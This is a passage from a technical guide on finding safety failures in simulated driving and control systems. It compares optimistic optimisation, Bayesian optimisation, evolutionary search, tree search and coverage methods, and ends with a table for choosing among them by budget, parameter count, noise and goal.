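HooVer's early disadvantage can be explained by treating each cell as represented by its centre. With s = 0.0003 and cells 1/16 wide, the centres nearest to the peak have a failure probability of 0.0004, which a few runs cannot distinguish from 0. With cells 1/32 wide, that probability is 0.06. HooVer therefore has to divide the square into roughly 1,000 cells before it gets useful information about where the peak is, and only then can it concentrate its runs there.

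κ varies less and less in smaller cells around the bump's peak, unlike at a cliff. With alternating cuts, the variation within the cell that contains the peak falls below half the bump's height at depth 6 for s = 0.1 and at depth 14 for s = 0.0003, so a bump with 1/333 of the area needs eight more levels. Beyond those depths, the variation roughly halves with each level in both cases. At a cliff, even the smallest cells around the worst case contain both the maximum and values beyond the edge, so the variation never shrinks and no ν and ρ can describe it.

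The strip from 0.10 to 0.11 behaves more like the bump than the cliff, despite its vertical sides. A setting in the middle of the strip has failing settings all around it, so the cell that contains it eventually lies wholly inside the strip. The smoothness assumption holds for the strip, but only with a ν of about 65, which is 130 times the value that fits the tent.

These results are encouraging for HOO, but the test is limited because the bump is a smooth function with a single peak in the middle of the square. PlasmaLab's difficulties with it also do not show how HooVer would have done against an even grid.

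### No search works for every function

Bubeck and Munos prove that some assumption about κ is necessary. If κ can be any function, a strategy whose expected simple regret shrinks to zero for every κ exists only if the set of settings is countable, meaning that they can all be listed one after another. The speeds between 24 and 32 metres per second can't be listed this way, so no such strategy exists for a continuous parameter.

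Suppose κ is 0 everywhere except at one setting, where it is 1. Until a search tries that setting, all its results are 0, and it chooses its runs exactly as it would if there were no failure. Even an endless search makes only countably many runs, so it has no chance of trying most settings, and the failure could be at any of them.

A failure at a single point would hardly matter in practice, because a continuously varying speed almost never takes one exact value, but a similar limit applies to wider failures. Suppose κ is 0 outside a strip that covers a share w of the space. The strip could be in any of 1/w non-overlapping places, and N runs can test at most N of them. If each place is equally likely, no search has more than an N·w chance of finding the strip. For w = 1%, being certain of finding it takes at least 100 runs, and 100 evenly spaced settings are enough. With two parameters and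 a failing square 1% wide in each, it takes 10,000. Optimistic methods can do better only when κ rises towards the failure.

Bubeck and Munos also prove that a single strategy can shrink simple regret to zero for every continuous κ. The strategy keeps drawing new random settings from the whole space, reruns all the earlier ones to average out the noise, and recommends one with the best average. This works because a continuous function stays close to its maximum over some small region, which random draws eventually hit. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, since the region can be arbitrarily small.

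### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest protection is to reserve part of the budget for random or evenly spaced settings. A tester who sets aside 300 of 1,000 runs for random sampling has a 95% chance of hitting a failing region that covers 1% of the space. The optimistic search loses little where κ is smooth. In the worst-behaved case with d = 1, its error shrinks like 1/n, so 700 runs instead of 1,000 make the error bound about 43% larger. However, 300 random runs have only a 3% chance of hitting a region that covers 0.01% of the space. They could also miss a small failing region in a large leaf, which may have caused the one outlier in the four-parameter braking study.

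Tests by Awasthi and colleagues suggest that such a reserve can be more useful than a greedy search. They varied the speeds of two cars and the distance between them. On a full grid of 1,331 settings, a car left the road in 56 runs and the solver failed at the start in 52. They then tried to find both kinds of failure with several versions of Bayesian optimisation, giving each version ten attempts of at most 150 runs. A greedy version that used only displacement as its score missed one kind in five of its ten attempts, while a version that explored more found both every time. If the grid is representative of the whole space, 150 random runs would miss one kind only about once in 240 attempts.

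A graded score gives the search a slope to follow. In the pedestrian example, the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian decreases steadily as the start time approaches the dangerous range, whereas the impact speed stays at 0. The engineer must check that the new score still reaches its threshold exactly when the requirement fails. The engineer also has to choose a score for aborted runs. Giving every solver failure the highest κ would stop the search from treating it as harmless, but the score would still jump at the edges of the region where the solver fails. A measure of how close the solver came to having no solution would be better, if the software provides one.

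Sometimes no single score covers all the failures. When Awasthi and colleagues extended their test to six parameters, including wind and road friction, a search that used only displacement once needed 472 runs to find a solver failure. About 3.6% of the grid settings had one, so random sampling would need about 28 runs on average. The team then alternated between displacement and the solver's pass/fail status at each step, which reduced the average, median and spread of the number of runs needed. The improvement probably came from exploration, because the pass/fail score has no slope to follow and the search therefore moves into untested areas.

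A tester who knows where the software switches modes can cut the partition tree there first. In the cliff example, a first cut at x = 0.7 puts the whole jump on a cell boundary. κ then rises steadily to the right edge of the left cell, and DOO with a suitable allowance can optimise it without difficulty. If the strip came from a control mode that is active between 0.10 and 0.11, the first run in a separate cell for that mode would reveal the failure. Grill and colleagues point out that a perfectly adapted partition, such as one that isolates the worst case in the first cut, makes any function trivial to optimise. Building such a partition requires already knowing where the worst case is.

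This takes as much exploration as a first cut between dry and wet roads, and the amount grows quickly, because ten switches that apply to different parameters can create up to 1,024 cells. Many systems also switch on quantities that are not input parameters. The charger switches at a battery temperature of 40 °C, and the tester would have to run the simulator to find out which combinations of air temperature and current lead there.

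The last remedy is a larger allowance. With ν = 65 and ρ = 1/3, DOO finds the strip after 77 runs, as SequOOL does, because both begin with something close to an even grid. On the tent without the strip, however, DOO needs 569 runs to rule out κ ≥ 1.05 with ν = 65, compared with three with ν = 1/2. The extra runs are reasonable for protection against a 1% strip, but the tester has to decide in advance how narrow a strip to guard against, because a narrower one needs a larger ν and more runs. No choice of ν works if there is a cliff at the maximum.

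Experience with an easy function can lead a tester to choose a small ρ instead. *Verification and Parameter Synthesis for Stochastic Systems using Optimistic Optimization* also compares different upper limits for ρ on a model of cars driving in a line. With limits of 0.90 and 0.95, the tree was 12 to 14 levels deep and the worst failure probability HooVer found was about 0.964. With 0.80 or less, the tree was about 25 levels deep and HooVer found 0.972 to 0.976. The resulting advice, to choose a small limit when the smoothness is unknown, suits this model because failures are very common from the worst starts, but it would be risky for a narrow peak. With ν = 1, which HooVer uses, ρ = 0.9 gives a valid allowance for the narrowest bell-shaped bump, but ρ = 0.8 does not. A search with a small ρ can still find such a bump, as DOO's results with a poorly chosen ρ on the charger suggest, but the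 guarantee no longer applies.

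## When is another search method the better choice?

Another method is often better than DOO, SOO or HOO if the tester can run only a few hundred simulations, has many parameters, must search over inputs that change during a run, or wants to find every failing region. Switching usually means giving up the proven error bounds.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation usually models κ with a Gaussian process, which predicts κ at every untested setting and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. Awasthi and colleagues used a Gaussian process that assumes κ is smooth and learns from the runs how quickly κ changes along each parameter, so the tester need not supply ν and ρ. The more exploratory version of their search draws one random function from the fitted Gaussian process and next simulates the setting where that function peaks.

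A Gaussian process can learn more than SOO from a small number of runs, because it uses each result to improve its predictions in the whole neighbourhood, whereas SOO uses a result only to rank the cell it belongs to. But the Gaussian process's standard deviation cannot replace DOO's cap, because it does not reveal a narrow spike that no run has hit.

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs. In tests reported in *LAMBDA* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), Bayesian optimisation needed more than a minute to choose each batch of 50 settings once it had 2,000 results. At that rate, it would need about two hours per batch after 10,000 runs. Preux and colleagues ran 100,000 evaluations with SOO on ten parameters in about three minutes, or 2 milliseconds each. This difference is decisive if a simulation takes a hundredth of a second, but irrelevant if it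 takes an hour.

Bayesian optimisation can also combine simulators of different quality. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) describes a method that picks the setting and simulator expected to give the most information about the worst case per unit of computation. A simplified simulator that needs a tenth of the computation is the better choice whenever a run on it gives more than a tenth of the information from a full run. The method found failures with less computation than Bayesian optimisation on the full simulator alone. A failure in the simplified simulator still needs a check in the full one.

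### Bayesian optimisation against a full grid

Awasthi and colleagues also compared Bayesian optimisation with their full grid of 1,331 runs. The search started with 15 spread-out runs and continued until it had found one road departure and one solver failure. The versions that found both in all ten attempts needed fewer than 100 runs on average. With six parameters, the team reported that the search needed two orders of magnitude fewer runs than a grid of 19,800 settings.

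A full grid is a weak baseline because it keeps running after it has found both kinds of failure. The study has no random baseline, but we can estimate how one would perform from the grid results. With three parameters, about 4% of the settings fail in each way, so random sampling would need about 37 runs on average to find one failure of each kind. With six parameters, the average is about 28 runs, fewer than the 30 that Bayesian optimisation used before its first guided choice.

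The study therefore shows that an exploratory search can find both kinds of failure reliably, but not that it finds them faster than chance.

### Evolutionary search and the benchmark of SOO

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a common choice for problems with dozens of parameters because it needs no partition. It draws a batch of settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. Like SOO, it uses only the ranking of the results, and it takes little computing time to choose each batch. It returns a single peak, which may be local, so testers usually restart it several times.

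Preux and colleagues compared SOO only with DIRECT, on ten-parameter versions of the 30 functions from a 2014 optimisation competition, with 100,000 evaluations per function. SOO got closer to the minimum on 21 functions, DIRECT on four, and they tied on five, but SOO's lead was more than 1% of the minimum on only 12 of its 21 wins. On a function with a very narrow valley, DIRECT ended at 3.6 times the minimum and SOO at about a million times the minimum. The benchmark did not include CMA-ES, so the results don't show whether SOO performs as well as evolutionary search.

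SOO's results on eight functions were at most about 0.5% worse with 100 parameters than with 10, although the team had expected it to do badly beyond five. Five of those eight results are weak evidence, because SOO had probably found a plateau or another easy point. On those five functions, SOO and DIRECT stopped at the same value, 20 or 200 above the minimum, and SOO stopped at almost exactly that value with 100 parameters too.

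SOO is better at finding a promising area than at finding the best point within it. Preux and colleagues gave the last 5% of the budget to a local optimiser, which improves one point step by step. This lowered the result on the second-worst function from 1,139 times the minimum to the minimum. With 30 parameters, the result was still 309 times the minimum. A safety tester can use a local optimiser in the same way when the highest κ from SOO is just below the threshold.

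### Inputs that change during the run

A driver changes the throttle and brake many times in a run, so a test needs more than one value for each. In *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018) split each run of a car model into five intervals with constant throttle and brake, which gives ten parameters. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree in which each level sets the throttle and brake ranges for one interval. Each node has 15 branches, one for each combination of three throttle ranges and five brake ranges.

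The search chooses among branches with a bonus like the one in the slot-machine rule, and it opened at most 40 of the 813,616 nodes in the full tree. To score each new node, a local optimiser spends 5 to 15 seconds looking for the worst run within the chosen ranges. Each node therefore takes many simulations, so the method needs a fairly fast simulator. It returns one failing input signal.

Zhang and colleagues tried ten times to violate each of eight requirements on models of a car's transmission, a fuel controller and a robot. The table shows how many of the 80 attempts succeeded. The last column is for a version of the search that opens new branches more selectively.

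| Local optimiser | Alone | With the tree | With the selective tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 56 | 73 | 75 |
| Nelder–Mead with restarts | 30 | 66 | 67 |
| Simulated annealing | 25 | 65 | 69 |

Random sampling succeeded 41 times, more often than two of the three optimisers did when used alone. On one requirement for the fuel controller, it succeeded in all ten trials, while no guided method succeeded in more than eight.

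The tree helped most where the score was misleading. One requirement was that the car's speed stay below 100 for the first 29 seconds or above 65 in the last second. To violate it, the car must go fast and then brake hard. The score is the larger of the two safety margins, so reducing the smaller one does not change it. Random sampling never violated this requirement, CMA-ES did so in four of ten trials, and the tree with CMA-ES did so in seven. The extra exploration slows the search on easier problems. CMA-ES alone violated another requirement in every trial, taking 194 seconds on average, and adding the tree raised the average to about 700 seconds.

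A language model can use the meaning of the signals to choose inputs. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) gave a model the requirement, the names of the signals and the results of earlier runs, and asked it for the next input. It needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements. On six of them it usually found a violation on the first run.

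In one example, a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. A person who knows that the input includes a throttle would try full throttle, which takes the car to 120.2. A numerical search has only ten unnamed numbers to work with. SOO would approach the violation slowly because it simulates the centres of cells. With three-way splits, the highest throttle it can try is 83% after one cut of that parameter, 94% after two and 98% after three, and it has ten parameters to cut.

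The comparison includes existing tools such as Bayesian optimisation, surrogate models and Monte Carlo tree search, but not DOO, SOO or HOO, so it does not show how optimistic optimisation would rank. The language model also gives no bound on κ when it finds no violation.

*Adaptive stress testing* changes the environment at every time step, for example by moving a pedestrian or adding sensor noise. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses these disturbances and gets a higher reward for a failure that requires only likely disturbances. A failure that requires one disturbance with a 1% chance scores higher than one that requires two independent disturbances with a 5% chance each, because the chance of both is only 0.25%. The tester needs to know these probabilities, and the method returns a likely path to failure.

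A five-second simulation with ten time steps per second and three disturbances per step has 150 parameters, far too many for a partition tree. Reinforcement learning is an alternative, but the agent needs many simulations to learn. Awasthi and colleagues object to reinforcement learning in general because training must restart whenever the tested software changes and because a badly chosen reward can lead to physically implausible failures.

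### What many parameters do to a partition

Halving the range of each of D parameters produces 2^D cells, which is 1,024 cells for 10 parameters and about a million for 20. A budget of 1,000 runs would not cover all the cells even for 10 parameters, and each cell would still span half of every range.

An optimistic search can avoid creating all these cells by following a single branch, where ten two-way splits halve all ten sides in 20 runs. This works only if κ at the centre of a large cell indicates the correct half each time. If the first ten cuts give no useful guidance, the search has to open about 1,000 cells before it can concentrate its runs.

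The simplest remedy is to leave out parameters that hardly matter. In the six-parameter test by Awasthi and colleagues, the car's starting position within its lane had little effect, and dropping it would halve the number of cells from 64 to 32. But a parameter that has little effect in most of the space can be decisive in one part of it. If road friction matters only at high speed, a tester who checks it only at low speed would wrongly discard it.

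*Random embedding* can help when the tester does not know which parameters matter. Suppose κ depends on 20 parameters only through two combinations of them, such as a speed difference and a distance. The tester draws a random matrix A with 20 rows and 2 columns, and searches over a vector y of two numbers. For each y, the simulator runs the setting x = Ay, with any value outside its range moved to the nearest limit. A tree over y needs only four cells to halve the range of both numbers.

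The random matrix may miss the worst case. *Embedded Bandits for Large-Scale Black-Box Optimization* (Al-Dujaili and Suresh, 2016) gives the standard result for parameters scaled to between −1 and 1. If each of the d coordinates of y runs from −d/η to d/η, the search space contains a worst case with probability at least 1 − η. For d = 2 and η = 0.2, each coordinate runs from −10 to 10 and the risk of missing the worst case is at most 20%. A second independent matrix lowers this limit to 4%, but the two searches must share the simulation budget.

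Al-Dujaili and Suresh build one optimistic tree over y, instead of running a separate search for each matrix, and try some points with several matrices. At the centre, where y = 0, all matrices give the same setting, so one run is enough. Farther out, the results can differ more between matrices, so they allow more runs per point. Their algorithm clearly outperformed other embedding methods on functions that depend on only a few combinations of parameters.

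Random embedding also works with other search methods. *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (2013) introduced it for Bayesian optimisation, and *A dimensionality reduction technique for unconstrained global optimization of functions* (2020) tested it with DIRECT and two other solvers. The main doubt is whether real systems depend on so few combinations. *Automated Random Embedding for Practical Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Effective Dimension* (2026) notes that they seldom do so exactly, and uses the looser condition that the remaining directions have only a small effect. In a safety test, even a small effect could move κ across the threshold.

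Sometimes the tester can choose a small parameter space from the start. An image classifier may have a million input values, but a test of how it handles rotated and enlarged images has only two parameters, the angle and the scale. DOO and SOO suit such a test, although they cannot find failures caused by other changes to the image.

### Finding every failing region

DOO placed almost all its battery charger runs in one corner of the search space, and other guided searches have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues designed LAMBDA to cover all settings above a threshold. It splits the space with boundaries learned from the results, so that each cut separates high values from low ones. If a large cell and a tiny one have six runs each, LAMBDA gives the large cell a bigger bonus because it is less densely sampled, while HOO's noise term is the same for both because it depends only on the number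 of runs.

The F2 score, used here to measure coverage, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed failures more than false alarms. A search that mapped one of four equal regions perfectly and missed the others would score 0.29. On a test function with two parameters and four failing regions, LAMBDA stayed above 0.95 after 1,500 runs, while random sampling needed about 50,000 to match it. The algorithm that LAMBDA extends found only one region and stayed at about 0.25.

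On a harder function with five parameters and five small regions, LAMBDA reached an average score of 0.98 after 50,000 runs. Random sampling and two evolutionary methods found none of the regions in the same number of runs. The next best method was TuRBO, which runs several local versions of Bayesian optimisation at once. It averaged 0.89, but its worst attempt scored 0.45. Wu and colleagues estimate that random sampling would need 300 million runs to match LAMBDA, 6,000 times as many. However, 50,000 runs of a one-minute simulation would still take about 35 days on one computer.

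LAMBDA's advantage was much smaller in a driving test with two parameters, the distance to a braking car ahead and the speed of a car behind in the next lane. It averaged 0.96 after 5,000 runs, but random sampling also scored above 0.9. Wu and colleagues point out that the failing regions were large and nearly connected. A full grid of 10,000 runs took them about 33 hours.

In *Make Full Use of Testing Information*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) present ITEM, a follow-up to their earlier method. It searches for the edges of the failing regions by giving a bonus to cells that contain both safe and failing runs. Scoring runs by how close κ is to the threshold has the same aim. ITEM also trains a model on some of the runs and stops the search once the model predicts the rest well enough and they cover at least 80% of a coarse grid.

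In a three-parameter test where another car cuts in, ITEM stopped after 2,750 runs and scored 0.947 against a grid of 27,000 points. On an artificial four-parameter function where only 0.004% of the space fails, it scored 0.962 after 30,000 runs. Random sampling would find about one failure on average in that many runs.

ITEM reports each failing region as a box, and the box becomes a less accurate description as the number of parameters grows. A box that covers 90% of a region's width along each of four parameters covers only 66% of its volume. The box is therefore a guide to where to test, and inputs outside it may also fail.

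### Choosing by budget, parameters, noise and goal

Before choosing a guided search, a tester should try about 100 random settings. If at least 3% of the space fails, those runs have at least a 95% chance of including a failure, and random sampling may be all the tester needs. If none of them fails, the results can serve as initial data for Bayesian optimisation and as a safeguard against surprises. SOO cannot easily reuse them because it needs results from the centres of its cells.

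The table gives starting points for cases where random sampling is not enough. The limits are rough because few studies compare these methods on the same simulator.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few hundred slow runs, at most about 10 parameters | Bayesian optimisation with an exploratory rule | learns the most from each run |
| About 1,000 runs or more, up to 5 parameters, no noise | SOO or SequOOL, then a local optimiser | little tuning and little computing time |
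| The tester needs an upper limit on κ and can justify an allowance | DOO | its cap can rule out a violation |
| Noisy results and thousands of fast runs | HOO, or POO if the smoothness is unknown | averages results within cells |
| Noisy results and few runs | Bayesian optimisation with a noise term | shares information between settings |
| More than 10 parameters and many fast runs | CMA-ES with restarts, or random embedding if few combinations matter | avoids a partition of the full space |
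| Inputs that change during the run | Monte Carlo tree search with a local optimiser, or a language model if the signals have clear names | uses the order of events or their meaning |
| Every failing region, with thousands of runs | LAMBDA, or ITEM for the edges | spreads runs over separate regions |
| Probability of failure | a search followed by importance sampling | corrects for the uneven choice of settings |

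Two rows of the table can apply to the same problem. If a tester has three parameters, a slow simulator and a legal duty to show that κ stays below a limit, Bayesian optimisation will probably find a violation sooner, but only DOO can show that there is none. It makes sense to run Bayesian optimisation first and use DOO only if no violation is found, because a single violation is enough to show that κ can exceed the limit.

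The choice of method also depends on how often the test will run. Engineers who change the software every week should first repeat the settings that failed before, which takes only a few runs. A search that needs long training is hard to justify in that case, whereas SOO can start again on the new version without preparation.
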